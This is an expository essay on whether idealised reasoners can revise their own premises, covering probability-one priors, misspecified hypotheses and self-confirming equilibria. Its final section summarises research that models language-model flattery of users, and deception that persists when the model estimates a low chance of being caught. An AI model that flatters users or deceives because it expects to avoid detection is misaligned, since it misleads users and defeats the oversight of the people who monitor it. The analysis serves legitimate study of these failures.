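# Can an idealised reasoner question its own premises?

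## What it means for a reasoner to question a premise

An idealised reasoner is a simplified, usually mathematical, model of something that draws conclusions from what it already accepts. Probability theorists study a reasoner that assigns every claim a probability and updates it as evidence comes in. Logicians study one that derives theorems from axioms, and decision theorists study agents that choose actions to pursue a goal. A premise, in the broad sense used here, is anything that a reasoner's conclusions depend on and that it did not derive. Examples are starting probabilities, a list of possibilities, axioms, a goal or a rule for handling evidence. Whether a reasoner can discover that a premise is false, and do anything about it, depends a good deal on which part of the model the premise belongs to.

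### Rules and reasons

Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) is the best-known short treatment of one part of the problem. It uses an argument from Euclid. Premise A is that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and premise B is that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. The conclusion, Z, is that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts A and B but not yet Z, because he does not yet accept a further claim, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. When Achilles asks him to accept C, he does, but he points out that getting from A, B and C to Z relies on another claim, D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts D too, and Achilles has to add E. Months later Achilles is still writing, and the Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps so far, with several million to go.

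Achilles goes wrong early, when he agrees to treat the inference from A and B to Z as another premise. A rule of inference is something a reasoner applies to premises, and adding more premises does not apply it. Platonic Realms' *Carroll's Paradox* gives the usual lesson for logic, which is that even the best axioms settle nothing until someone also specifies the rules for deducing things from them. The dialogue drew no replies during Carroll's lifetime, according to Abeles and Moktefi's (2017) introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, though philosophers of logic now consider it a classic.

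Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and AI, retold the story in terms of minds and programs in *Created Already In Motion* (2008). In his version, a mind needs a "dynamic", a process that adds Y to its beliefs whenever they already include X and "if X then Y". A rock has no such process, so it never comes to believe Y, however many conditionals it is offered. A reader objected below the essay that the regress starts again, because the first dynamic would need a second one to set it running. Yudkowsky answered that a dynamic is an event in a physical system and needs no further statement to authorise it. This answer stops the regress but doesn't show that the process is a good one. Another reader made this complaint, saying that having to start somewhere doesn't mean one has started in the right place.

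That complaint belongs to an older regress about reasons, which starts when someone asserts a claim and a sceptic asks why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism* sets out the ancient version, named after Agrippa. The speaker may offer no reason, which leaves a bare assertion, return to a claim he has already used, which makes a circle, or keep giving new reasons without end. The sceptic holds that none of these justifies anything and concludes that we should suspend judgment about everything.

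Philosophers who maintain that some beliefs are justified have defended each of the three endings. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology*, foundationalists want a chain of reasons that is finite and does not repeat, coherentists (at least the simplest kind) want one that is finite and repeats, and infinitists want one that never ends or repeats.

- **A foundation.** Some beliefs get their support from something other than beliefs, usually experience. The foundationalist then has to explain why an experience supports one belief and not another. Some say that there is no further explanation. Others say that the experience is a reliable sign of the truth, which the believer cannot check from the inside.
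- **A circle.** For coherentists the whole system of beliefs is what has or lacks justification, and it has more of it the better it hangs together. Against this, suppose that a person reading and a person swimming swap their entire systems of beliefs. Each system is as coherent as before, yet the reader now believes that she is swimming.
- **An endless chain.** Nobody holds infinitely many beliefs, though the infinitist can reply that further reasons only need to be available on request. It is harder to see why a long series of unsupported beliefs should do what a single one cannot.

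A fourth answer, rooted in Wittgenstein's late notes, is that chains of reasons end in posits, which are neither justified nor unjustified. Formal models of rationality look most like this, since the prior or the axioms are simply given. One of Wittgenstein's examples was the claim that nobody has been to the moon, which people once took for granted and argued from, but which has since turned out to be open to revision. So a claim can be a starting point at one time and open to correction at another.

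### Repairs at sea

In 1932 Otto Neurath, an Austrian philosopher and social scientist of the Vienna Circle, wrote that people who revise their knowledge are "like sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea", with no dry dock. In another version, quoted in the New World Encyclopedia's *Otto Neurath*, the sailors replace one beam at a time while the rest of the ship supports the work. Neurath applied this even to reports of observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Otto Neurath* explains that when a report and a theory conflict, he allowed scientists to cancel the report. He also held that hypotheses can be tested only in clusters, so a failed prediction shows that some part of the cluster is wrong but not which one, and scientists have to decide.

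So the sailors can replace any plank, as long as most of the others stay in place. But they also have tools and some idea of what a sound ship is, and the image leaves open whether they can replace those too.

Yudkowsky took up that question in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008). His test case is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest theory that fits the facts. Two reasons to trust the razor are that it has worked before and that the universe looks like a place where it would work. Both reasons already assume the razor, or assume that the future will resemble the past. Yudkowsky accepts this circularity, but he distinguishes declaring an assumption off limits from continuing to examine it with a mind built on it. He argues that the second is all anyone can do, and that it can still lead a person to change the assumption.

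Yudkowsky argues that this does not also license believing a holy book on the book's own testimony, because any reason to doubt the book is also a reason to doubt its claims about itself. He also asks for a plausible account of how the belief came to match the world. There is no such account for a sheet of paper that reads "Everything on this sheet is true" and "A helium atom has a mass of 20 grams," because nothing connects the sheet to any helium.

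This is sensible advice, though a reasoner who follows it may end up endorsing a bad method. Yudkowsky describes possible minds that expect whatever has worked to stop working. If asked why they keep a method that always fails, they would answer that it has never worked before. He argues that natural selection would have weeded out such brains, but this is a good argument only to someone who already learns from the past. He also concedes that he has only common sense to tell a good loop of justification from a bad one. So self-examination can repair a mind that starts out good enough to notice its failures, but it is not guaranteed to help other minds.

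### The two toolkits

The same essay gives an example of how much a starting point can matter. Nine balls are drawn from an urn, three red and six white. If the urn-maker picked a number at random between 0 and 1 and made that the chance of red on every draw, the probability that the next ball is red is 4/11, by a formula of Laplace's that adds one to the count of reds and two to the count of draws. If instead the urn began with ten red and ten white balls and nobody puts any back, seven of the remaining eleven are red, so the probability is 7/11. The same evidence therefore makes white more likely under the first assumption and red more likely under the second.

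Each of these reasoners is sure how the urn came about. One can take the example a step further and let a reasoner be unsure. Call the two stories Random and Fixed, and give each a probability of 1/2. Those two numbers are its **prior**, the probabilities it holds before the evidence under discussion. The **likelihood** is the probability that a hypothesis gives to a piece of evidence. Under Random, every count of reds from zero to nine is equally probable, so three reds have a likelihood of 0.10. Under Fixed, counting the possible draws gives about 0.15. **Bayes' rule** combines prior and likelihood, with the upright bar standing for "given":

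P(Fixed | draws) = P(draws | Fixed) × P(Fixed) / P(draws)

= (0.15 × 0.5) / (0.15 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5) = 0.6

Bayes' rule is a theorem about probabilities that a reasoner holds at a single moment. Updating those probabilities over time requires a further rule, **conditionalization**, under which the new probability of A after learning E is the old probability of A given E. A reasoner that follows this rule raises its probability of Fixed from 0.5 to 0.6, and its probability of red on the next draw becomes about 0.53.

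This reasoner tested something that the first two assumed. To do so, it needed its own premises: the even split and the assumption that the urn-maker did one of exactly two things.

Logic has a different set of tools. A **formal system** is a language together with axioms and rules of proof that a machine can check. Take a tiny one whose sentences are sums, such as 1 + 1 = 2, and denials of sums, such as 1 + 1 ≠ 3. It has one axiom, 0 + 0 = 0, and one rule: given a sum, add one to either number on the left and one to the total. A **proof** is a list in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. Here is a proof of 1 + 1 = 2:

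0 + 0 = 0

1 + 0 = 1

1 + 1 = 2

A system is **consistent** if it proves no contradiction, and **sound** if it proves only truths. The tiny system is both. If we replace its axiom with 0 + 0 = 1, it proves 1 + 1 = 3 and endless other falsehoods, so it is unsound, but it is still consistent because it never proves a denial. Adding 0 + 0 ≠ 1 as a second axiom would make it inconsistent as well. Every sound system is consistent, because a sentence and its denial cannot both be true. But a consistent system can have a false axiom, so a reasoner that checks its axioms only for contradictions can miss it. Even that check is limited from inside the system, since by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

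### How a premise escapes revision

A false premise can survive for at least three different reasons, and the remedies differ.

The reasoner may be certain of the premise. If the prior of Fixed is 1 in the calculation above, the posterior is also 1, whatever the likelihoods, as long as the evidence is possible under Fixed. Statisticians call the advice to avoid such priors Cromwell's rule. Yudkowsky imagines someone who is certain that each sunrise depends on drawing a "yes" slip from a barrel with a limited supply. For that person, every sunrise makes the next one less probable, and no run of sunrises lowers their confidence in the barrel.

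The rival hypotheses may also be missing. The **hypothesis space** is the set of possibilities to which a reasoner gives any probability. Suppose that the balls came out in the order red, white, white, three times, because the urn-maker built a device that repeats the pattern. The tenth ball will be red, but the reasoner with two stories gives that a probability of 0.53. However long the pattern runs, all of its probability stays with Random and Fixed. Its model is **misspecified**, meaning that it does not include the process that produces the data. The reasoner may feel undecided throughout, but only between the stories on its list. Mathematically, an omitted hypothesis behaves much like one with probability zero, but a reasoner can at least name the claims that it has ruled out.

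The third possibility is that the premise is part of how the reasoner revises its beliefs. Conditionalization is not one of the hypotheses about the urn, so no draw makes it more or less probable. Devitt and Roberts (2023), in *Changing Our Logic*, compare a mechanical calculator with a computer. The calculator adds by rules that are built into its gears and not written down anywhere. The computer follows a program that someone can rewrite, but only because other rules, which no program states, are built into its hardware. Software can take over many of the rules, but some must remain in the hardware.

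### Doubting, testing, replacing

Questioning a premise can mean doubting it, testing it or replacing it. Doubting a premise means having less than full confidence in it. Testing it means looking for evidence that is more probable if the premise is true than if some rival is. Replacing it means reasoning from something else instead. A reasoner can doubt a premise without being able to test it. For example, if every possible draw were as likely under Random as under Fixed, draws from the urn could never help the reasoner decide between them. A reasoner's premise can also change without doubt or testing. Devitt and Roberts mention surgery and bumps on the head as causes, but set them aside as boring because the interesting changes are rational ones.

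Accepting a new rule of inference, even wholeheartedly, may not be enough to replace an old one. Saul Kripke raised this difficulty in 1974, drawing on Carroll, and Romina Padró named it the adoption problem. She imagines Harry, who has never inferred "this F is G" from "all Fs are G". Someone persuades him that all inferences of this form are valid. To apply that to the case in front of him, Harry must move from a claim about all such inferences to a claim about this one, which is the step he does not make.

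Devitt and Roberts reply that Harry can train. High jumpers learn the Fosbury flop by following instructions and practising until the movement is automatic, and Harry could learn to infer in the same way. Padró rules this out because she requires Harry to infer as he does solely because he accepts the principle. Devitt and Roberts answer that, by that standard, nobody could learn any skill from instructions. Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the 'Adoption Problem' and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, think that Kripke's version depends on assumptions one can reject, but they defend a revised version for a significant class of basic principles. Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) deny that the regress affects every rule, or that it affects the rules that matter in disputes over revising logic.

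The reply from training looks strong for people. It works because they can turn beliefs about reasoning into habits of reasoning, which a formal model cannot do unless its designer gives it a way to. Yudkowsky similarly observes that a program given proof that different source code would be better will not change unless it is already disposed to switch to code it believes is better.

### What the ideal leaves out

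Most of these models also leave out limits on time and memory, and the effort of thinking. In many of them, the reasoner sees every consequence of its beliefs at once. No person can do this, because every claim implies every logical truth, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and some logical truths are too complicated for anyone to parse. People often miss simple connections too. One commenter on *Created Already In Motion* observed that a person can know the word "aqueduct", and know that "aqua" is Latin for water, without ever connecting the two.

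In a bounded model, unlike a fully idealised one, the reasoner has limited steps or memory, so it matters which questions it takes up first and when it stops. Neurath was already stressing the limits of reasoning in 1913. He called the ideal of deciding everything by calculation, with no awareness of one's limits, pseudorationalism, and he was willing to let people draw lots when their reasons ran out.

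A bounded reasoner may keep a false premise only because it never did the calculation that would have exposed it. An ideal reasoner has no limits on computation, so if it cannot correct a false premise, the obstacle lies in its premises or its rules for revising them, and more computation would not help. Even if an ideal reasoner can correct a premise, a real one may not be able to, because the correction may take unlimited computation. For either kind of reasoner, the questions are which premises it can correct, how, and what the correction itself assumes.

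## A Bayesian who gives a claim probability one

Conditionalization cannot move a probability of 0 or 1. Take a claim H, and any evidence E to which the reasoner gave a positive probability. The proof takes two lines:

If P(H) = 0, then P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E) = 0, because "H and E" cannot be more probable than H.

If P(H) = 1, then P(not-H) = 0, so P(not-H | E) = 0 and P(H | E) = 1.

If the reasoner observes something it gave probability 0, the fraction becomes 0/0 and the rule gives no result. So even evidence that contradicts a belief held with probability 1 doesn't lead the reasoner to drop it.

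The same result is easier to picture in odds. The odds of H are its probability divided by the probability of not-H, and Bayes' rule multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, P(E | H) / P(E | not-H). Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the multiplication into addition:

new log-odds = old log-odds + log₂ [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

Log-odds can be measured in bits, where evidence twice as likely under H as under not-H adds one bit to the log-odds of H. Even odds are 0 bits, probability 1 is plus infinity and probability 0 is minus infinity. Adding a finite number to either infinity leaves it unchanged, so finitely strong evidence can't change a probability of 1 or 0. Yudkowsky, in *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1*, notes that a reasoner with finite log-odds also never reaches certainty through finitely many pieces of finitely strong evidence.

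Suppose a bag holds three coins, two fair and one with heads on both sides. Someone draws a coin, tosses it three times and gets three heads. A reasoner that gave each coin a prior of 1/3 starts with odds of 1 to 2 on the double-headed coin. Three heads are certain with that coin and have a chance of 1/8 with a fair one, so the odds become 8 to 2, or a probability of 80%. The base-2 logarithm of the odds, measured in bits, rises from −1 to 2.

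A reasoner that is sure all three coins are fair gives a double-headed coin a prior probability of 0, and that probability stays at 0 after three heads or a thousand. After the thousandth head, the reasoner still thinks tails is as likely as heads on the next toss.

A very small prior behaves differently from a prior of 0. A prior of one in a million is about −20 bits of log-odds, and each head adds one bit, so 20 heads bring the hypothesis that the coin is double-headed to roughly even odds. Ten more heads raise its probability above 99.9%. Before the first toss, a reasoner with this prior and one with a prior of 0 would have accepted almost exactly the same bets.

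### Cromwell's rule and regularity

Cromwell's rule is the advice to avoid priors of 0 and 1. The British statistician Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it was mistaken. Lindley exempted logical truths and falsehoods, so a reasoner may be certain that 2 + 2 = 4. Yudkowsky mentions that some people want to extend the rule to logical facts, though the standard axioms of probability require certainty about them.

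Philosophers call a similar requirement regularity. David Lewis held that a reasoner's initial probabilities should be regular, meaning that they give every contingent claim (one that could be either true or false) a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

In ordinary probability theory, nobody can meet this requirement once there are enough possibilities. At most two mutually exclusive possibilities can have a probability of 1/2 or more, at most three can have 1/3 or more, and so on, so all the possibilities with a positive probability can be put on a single numbered list. But an endless series of coin tosses has uncountably many possible outcomes, too many for any numbered list, so some of them must have probability 0. If the coin is fair, every individual sequence has probability 0, even though one of them will happen.

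Some defenders of regularity give each sequence an infinitesimal probability, which is above 0 but smaller than any ordinary fraction. Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that this doesn't help. An endless run of heads starting with the first toss must be half as probable as one starting with the second. He argued that the two should also be equally probable, because both are endless runs of heads with the same coin. Only 0 equals half of itself, so both probabilities would have to be 0. His opponents can answer that the run starting with the first toss needs one more head and so should be less probable.

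The forced zeros need not stop a reasoner from learning. If it spreads its prior smoothly over every possible bias of a coin, the claim that the chance of heads is exactly 1/3 starts at probability 0 and stays there, but the claim that the chance is within a thousandth of 1/3 starts above 0 and can rise towards 1. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, describes a theorem of David Freedman's for repeated processes with finitely many outcomes, such as coin tosses or die rolls. The reasoner is practically guaranteed to close in on the true chances if, and only if, its prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of them, however small. So a workable form of Cromwell's rule for these processes is to leave some probability near every possibility. When a process has infinitely many possible outcomes, a reasoner that follows this rule may still close in on the wrong chances.

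### When the evidence itself is doubtful

Even a reasoner with a careful prior soon becomes certain of some claims by conditionalizing. After the reasoner learns E, the new probability of E is the old probability of E given E, which is 1. *Bayesian Account of Diachronic Coherence and Dogmatic Attitudes* (2020), an essay in an undergraduate philosophy journal, makes this point against Lewis's proposal. Regular initial probabilities do not prevent dogmatism about contingent claims if every observation adds a claim that the reasoner can never give up.

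Giving a mistaken observation probability one can permanently rule out a true hypothesis. Suppose the coin from the bag is double-headed, and after two heads the reasoner gives that hypothesis a probability of 2/3. The third toss lands in poor light, and the reasoner mistakes it for tails. Conditionalizing on "tails" lowers the probability that the coin is double-headed to 0, and neither a thousand more heads nor a video of the third toss can raise it again.

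Richard Jeffrey's rule, from 1965, allows an observation to change the probability of E without making E certain. With P for the probabilities before the observation and P′ for those after it:

P′(H) = P(H | E) × P′(E) + P(H | not-E) × P′(not-E)

Let E be "the third toss was heads", and suppose that the glimpse leaves the reasoner 95% sure of tails. The probability that the coin is double-headed would be 0.8 given heads and 0 given tails, so it is now 0.8 × 0.05 + 0 × 0.95 = 0.04. That is low, but five more heads seen in good light would raise it to about 57%.

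Jeffrey's rule therefore lets a reasoner take back what it thought it saw, but it can't lower the probability of a claim that already has probability 1. Such a claim has probability 1 given E and given not-E, so any weighted average of the two is also 1. A claim with probability 0 stays at 0 for the same reason. The rule also takes the figure of 95% as given, so a reasoner with poor eyesight who trusts it too much could follow the rule perfectly and still go wrong.

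The 2020 essay argues that giving a claim probability one would be harmless if later evidence could lower it again, and that the mistake is therefore to treat conditionalization as the only rational way to change one's mind. This diagnosis is reasonable, but it leaves open what the other way would be.

### Trust in the source

Likelihoods are premises too. In the coin example, the reasoner assumed that the chance of hearing "heads" was the same as the chance of the coin landing heads, and never asked whether the person calling out the results was telling the truth.

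Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, work out what a reasoner does if it has doubts about this. Someone tells the reasoner how likely each signal is in each state of the world, and then a signal arrives. A Bayesian who takes those likelihoods at face value uses only their ratios, so a signal with likelihoods of 2/3 and 1/3 has the same effect as one with 0.0002 and 0.0001. Noor and Yang call this property Homogeneity and argue that it is what complete trust amounts to. They prove that if a reasoner gives up Homogeneity but keeps their other conditions for Bayesian updating, it behaves as if it applied Bayes' rule to a mixture:

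likelihood used = t × stated likelihood + (1 − t) × alternative likelihood

Here t is the reasoner's trust in what it was told, and the alternative is its other theory of where signals come from.

Their example is a text message asking for money. A relative sends one with probability 2/3 if they need money and 1/3 if they don't. For an acquaintance, the probabilities are 0.0002 and 0.0001. A scammer posing as either always asks. Suppose the recipient starts with even odds on need and 99% trust that the message is genuine. If it seems to come from the relative, the probability of need rises to about 66%, almost the same as with complete trust, and trust falls to 98%. If it seems to come from the acquaintance, the probability of need stays near 50% and trust falls to about 1.5%. The likelihood ratio for a genuine message is 2 to 1 in both cases, but a genuine request from an acquaintance is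 so rare that a scam explains the message much better.

So a reasoner can test a likelihood as it tests any other claim, by giving some probability to a rival. Many people seem to do this. Noor and Yang cite an experiment by Hu (2026) in which 95% of subjects behaved as though they were not completely confident in how their signals came about. But t and the alternative are themselves premises. If t is 1, no message, however bizarre, can lower it. And if the recipient's only alternative is a scammer who always asks for money, they can't conclude from any message that the sender is a relative who asks only when they don't need it.

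### Doubting the whole prior

These methods let a reasoner doubt one input at a time, but it might also wonder whether its whole prior is misleading it. Bayesians have long answered that enough evidence makes the choice of prior unimportant. *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, 2018) traces this defence to Leonard Savage. He showed in 1954 that investigators who share a finite list of statistical hypotheses, and give none of them an extreme probability, can be practically certain that shared evidence will bring them to agree.

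Joseph Doob's 1953 theorem covers a much wider range of hypotheses. In the version in *Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2021), a reasoner watches an endless sequence of zeros and ones appear digit by digit. It considers a hypothesis about the whole sequence, for example that from some point on, ones will always make up more than half of the digits so far. For almost any such hypothesis, the reasoner gives probability one to the prediction that its probability for the hypothesis will approach 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false.

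But that "probability one" comes from the reasoner's own prior. The reasoner that ruled out a double-headed coin is also certain that it will reach the truth about the coin, even though it never will if the coin is double-headed.

Belot argues that the theorem is worse than unhelpful, because it rules out a sensible kind of self-doubt. He considers a question that no finite amount of data can settle, such as whether the sequence will eventually repeat a single digit for ever. He calls a prior open-minded about this question if, whatever has appeared so far, some continuation would make the probability of "yes" at least 1/2 and another would make it less than 1/2.

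One can always build a sequence that defeats an open-minded prior. Its digits first make the reasoner favour "yes", then "no", then "yes" again, so the reasoner keeps changing its mind for ever. A reasoner whose prior isn't open-minded can avoid this, but at some point it stops responding to the evidence, and some continuations of the sequence will then prove it wrong. Belot shows that every prior fails on infinitely many sequences.

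He shows something stronger for open-minded priors. Suppose two players build a sequence by taking turns to add a block of digits of any finite length. Whatever the first player does, the second can make the reasoner change its mind on every turn, and so produce a sequence on which it fails. Mathematicians call a set of sequences comeagre if the second player can always force the result into it, and they regard such sets as large, or typical. So an open-minded Bayesian fails on typical sequences but, by the convergence theorem, must give probability 0 to failing.

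Belot shows that other methods do no better on these questions, so he doesn't blame Bayesians for the failures. Someone choosing between priors can see that each of them fails on infinitely many sequences and that adjusting a prior only changes which ones. She might reasonably settle on a favourite and still think it has some chance of failing. Belot's complaint is that, if she is a Bayesian, she cannot coherently do both.

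He anticipates the reply that rational people should avoid open-minded priors. Suppose an astronomer records, second by second, which of two points on Saturn's moon Hyperion is closer to the planet, and wants to know whether the record is periodic. She thinks the motion is probably chaotic, but chaotic motion can look periodic for long stretches. It would be odd if rationality required her to let some finite record settle the matter, whatever came after it.

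### How far the replies succeed

Simon Huttegger replies that topology has no bearing on what to believe. The strongest support for this comes from coin tossing. It seems rational to be certain that the proportion of heads in an endless series of fair tosses will approach one half. But the sequences that behave like this form a topologically small set, as Nielsen and Stewart point out in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*. In a topologically typical sequence, the proportion of heads swings forever between values close to 0 and values close to 1, which no one expects of a coin.

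This is a good reason not to require people to give every topologically large set some probability. Nielsen and Stewart argue that Belot never asked for that and needs only the weaker claim that such doubt is sometimes permissible. They compare him with Bruno de Finetti, who thought a person may regard a lottery with one ticket for every whole number as fair. The usual axioms rule this out. If each ticket has the same positive probability, the total is infinite, and if each has probability 0, the total is 0.

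The axiom responsible is countable additivity, under which the probabilities of an infinite list of exclusive claims must add up to the probability that one of them is true. De Finetti required this only for finite lists, and *Bayesian humility* (Elga 2015) does the same in reply to Belot. Doob's theorem depends on countable additivity, and a Bayesian who drops it can have any amount of doubt that she will reach the truth. Nielsen and Stewart extend the result with priors that give positive probability to each of their own comeagre sets of failures.

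Gong and colleagues object that these priors are humble in name only. Elga's example concerns the hypothesis that the long-run proportion of ones is 0.9. His reasoner is certain in advance that its probability for this hypothesis will converge to the wrong answer, yet it will then act on that answer as confidently as if it were right. In Cisewski and colleagues' variant, the probability stays at 1/2 forever. This looks more like humility, but the reasoner learns nothing about the hypothesis.

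Nielsen and Stewart's priors have similar problems. One kind gives a probability of, say, 50% to the hypothesis that the proportion of ones will swing for ever between the extremes. For every sequence but one, a finite amount of data reduces this probability to 0, where it stays even if the hypothesis is true. Another kind assigns the same probabilities as an ordinary prior to every finite run of data, but gives the hypothesis probability 1 from the start. No observation can change that, even though the prior was designed to let a reasoner doubt itself.

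Elga has therefore answered the charge as Belot stated it, since a Bayesian that gives up countable additivity can doubt its own convergence. The priors constructed so far don't let it do much with those doubts. For a Bayesian that keeps the axiom, Huttegger's reply shows that failure isn't likely just because it is topologically typical, but it doesn't let that Bayesian doubt its own prior. Dividing its probability between several priors is well worth doing, and is how the reasoner with a one-in-a-million prior recovers. But the mixture is itself a prior, so by Doob's theorem the Bayesian still gives its own convergence probability one.

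A reasoner could instead have a rule for abandoning its prior. Noor and Yang mention a model by Pietro Ortoleva (2012) in which an agent follows Bayes' rule until something sufficiently improbable happens, then reconsiders the prior. The reasoner that was sure all the coins were fair could give up that certainty in this way after thirty heads. It would need alternative priors and a threshold for surprise. It would also need a view about which features of the data should count as surprising, because any particular sequence of thirty fair tosses has a chance of about one in a billion.

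## A Bayesian whose hypotheses leave out the truth

A reasoner can avoid extreme priors and still become almost certain of a falsehood if the truth is missing from its hypothesis space. Suppose a reasoner watches tosses of a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 0.2 or that it is 0.9, and starts with even odds between them. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.2 by 0.2/0.9 = 2/9, and each tail multiplies them by 0.8/0.1 = 8, so one head and one tail together multiply them by 16/9. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the odds are about 3 trillion to one in favour of 0.2.

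The reasoner now expects heads on one toss in five, so it will bet 3 dollars on tails to win 1. It expects to gain an average of 20 cents a toss, but it actually loses an average of a dollar. Its confidence that the chance of heads is 0.2 tends to grow as its losses add up.

### The closest hypothesis

The 0.2 hypothesis wins because it is less wrong than its rival, by a measure called the **Kullback–Leibler divergence**. If outcomes really occur with probabilities P(x), and a hypothesis gives them probabilities Q(x), the divergence of the hypothesis from the truth is

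D(P ‖ Q) = the sum, over all outcomes x, of P(x) × ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

This is the average amount by which one observation favours the truth over the hypothesis, on a logarithmic scale. It is zero only if the hypothesis gives every outcome the right probability, and infinite if the hypothesis gives probability zero to something that does happen. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. For the coin:

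D(fair ‖ 0.2) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) ≈ 0.223

D(fair ‖ 0.9) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.511

The average toss moves the log-odds towards 0.2 by the difference, 0.288 nats. Over 100 tosses this adds up to 28.8 nats, which gives the odds of 3 trillion to one above. But in about 4% of runs of 100 tosses, there are 59 or more heads and the reasoner favours 0.9. After 1,000 tosses, the chance that it favours 0.9 is below one in a million.

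The closest hypothesis by this measure isn't always the one with the nearest number. Suppose a coin lands heads 10% of the time and the reasoner allows only 1% and 20%. Although 1% is slightly nearer, the reasoner will settle on 20%, because heads come up ten times as often as the 1% hypothesis predicts and each head counts heavily against it.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior (the reasoner's probabilities after the evidence) ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses, whether or not any of them is true. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits him as the first to study this limit and connects his result to the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*,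 showed that the posterior also gathers around the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth in models that a finite list of parameters can't describe. Such results need technical conditions, and Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples in which putting some prior probability near the closest hypothesis isn't enough.

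If several hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never settle among them, as Berk also showed. This can happen when a coin is fair but the reasoner considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 0.2 or that it is 0.8. Each head multiplies the odds of 0.8 by 4 and each tail divides them by 4, so from even starting odds, 55 heads and 45 tails give odds of about a million to one for 0.8. A later run of tails will reverse them, and the reasoner will keep switching between near-certainty in each of the two false hypotheses.

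The harm this does depends on what else is on the list. If the first reasoner had also allowed 0.49, it would have settled on that and lost almost nothing. Many useful scientific models are likewise false but close to the truth. But a posterior only compares the hypotheses on the list with one another, so the reasoner can't tell from a probability near 1 whether the winning hypothesis is nearly right or is far from the truth and only better than the others.

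### Choices that hide the error

The coin reasoner at least sees all the tosses, but an agent that acts on its beliefs may never produce the evidence that would count against them.

*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) describes an imaginary tribe, the Aitions, who perform a ritual before every dawn because they are certain that the sun would not rise without it. They value a morning with the ritual at 9 and expect 0 from a morning without it. They have never missed a day, so every sunrise fits their theory. Skipping the ritual once would refute the theory, but given their beliefs it would be irrational to skip it.

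Halpern and colleagues contrast the Aitions with a colonial governor who pays a bounty for dead cobras. He expects a payoff of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it. Residents start breeding cobras to collect the bounty, some of the snakes escape, and his payoff is −5. He had given this outcome probability zero, so ordinary conditionalization doesn't determine what he should believe next. Halpern and colleagues therefore give each agent a conditional probability system, which specifies its beliefs after every possible observation, including those it considers impossible. Under his system, the governor adopts the true model and withdraws the bounty. The Aitions' system would also lead them to the true model after a certain observation, but they never make that observation.

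Game theorists call a situation like the Aitions' a **self-confirming equilibrium**. Each player does what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs fit everything the player then observes. But their beliefs about what would happen if they acted differently can be wrong. Pierpaolo Battigalli introduced the idea in 1987, and Drew Fudenberg and David Levine did so independently in 1993.

A self-confirming belief has to match what the agent observes. In 2016, Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo relaxed this requirement for agents whose hypotheses may all fit the data badly. In a **Berk–Nash equilibrium**, the agent acts optimally given its beliefs, and it believes only the hypotheses that diverge least from the data its actions produce.

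An agent with a false model may never reach an equilibrium. In another of Halpern and colleagues' examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between right and left. It is sure that one succeeds 75% of the time and the other 50%, but it doesn't know which is which. Both actually succeed 50% of the time. After choosing right for a long time, the agent concludes that right is the 50% option and switches to left. The same thing then happens with left, so the agent keeps switching back and forth forever.

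### Approval and honesty

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) use Berk–Nash equilibrium to explain why language models flatter their users. Their agent can either agree with or correct users who believe something false. Each response has its own probability of winning the user's approval. The agent wrongly assumes that these two probabilities add up to 1, so the more often users approve of agreement, the less often it expects them to approve of correction.

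Suppose users approve of agreement 60% of the time and of correction 80% of the time. An agent that always agrees sees 60% approval and infers that corrections would get 40%, so it keeps agreeing. Some experimentation may not correct this mistake. If the agent corrects one user in five, its best-fitting hypothesis still puts approval at 52% for agreement and 48% for correction. Users approved 80% of its corrections, but none of its hypotheses allows both actions to be approved more than half the time.

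Xu and colleagues' theorem covers every combination of approval rates. Apart from borderline cases, there are four outcomes:

| True approval rates | What the agent does in the long run |
|---|---|
| Agreement above 50%, correction below | Agrees |
| Correction above 50%, agreement below | Corrects |
| Both above 50% | Either, depending on how it starts |
| Both below 50% | Can cycle between the two |

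An agent without the false assumption would learn to choose whichever action users approve of more. If users approve of most corrections and disapprove of most flattery, honesty is the only stable outcome for the agent with the assumption.

A second theorem concerns deception. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, a deceptive act scores 100 if the agent gets away with it and −100 if it gets caught, while an honest act scores 10. Deception therefore has the higher expected score if the chance of getting caught is below 45%. The agent estimates this chance from experience, but its estimate must stay within a fixed range. If the whole range lies below 45%, the agent keeps deceiving however often it gets caught. If the whole range lies above 45%, it is always honest. If the range includes values on both sides and the true chance is above 45%, honesty is an equilibrium, but deception can still recur.

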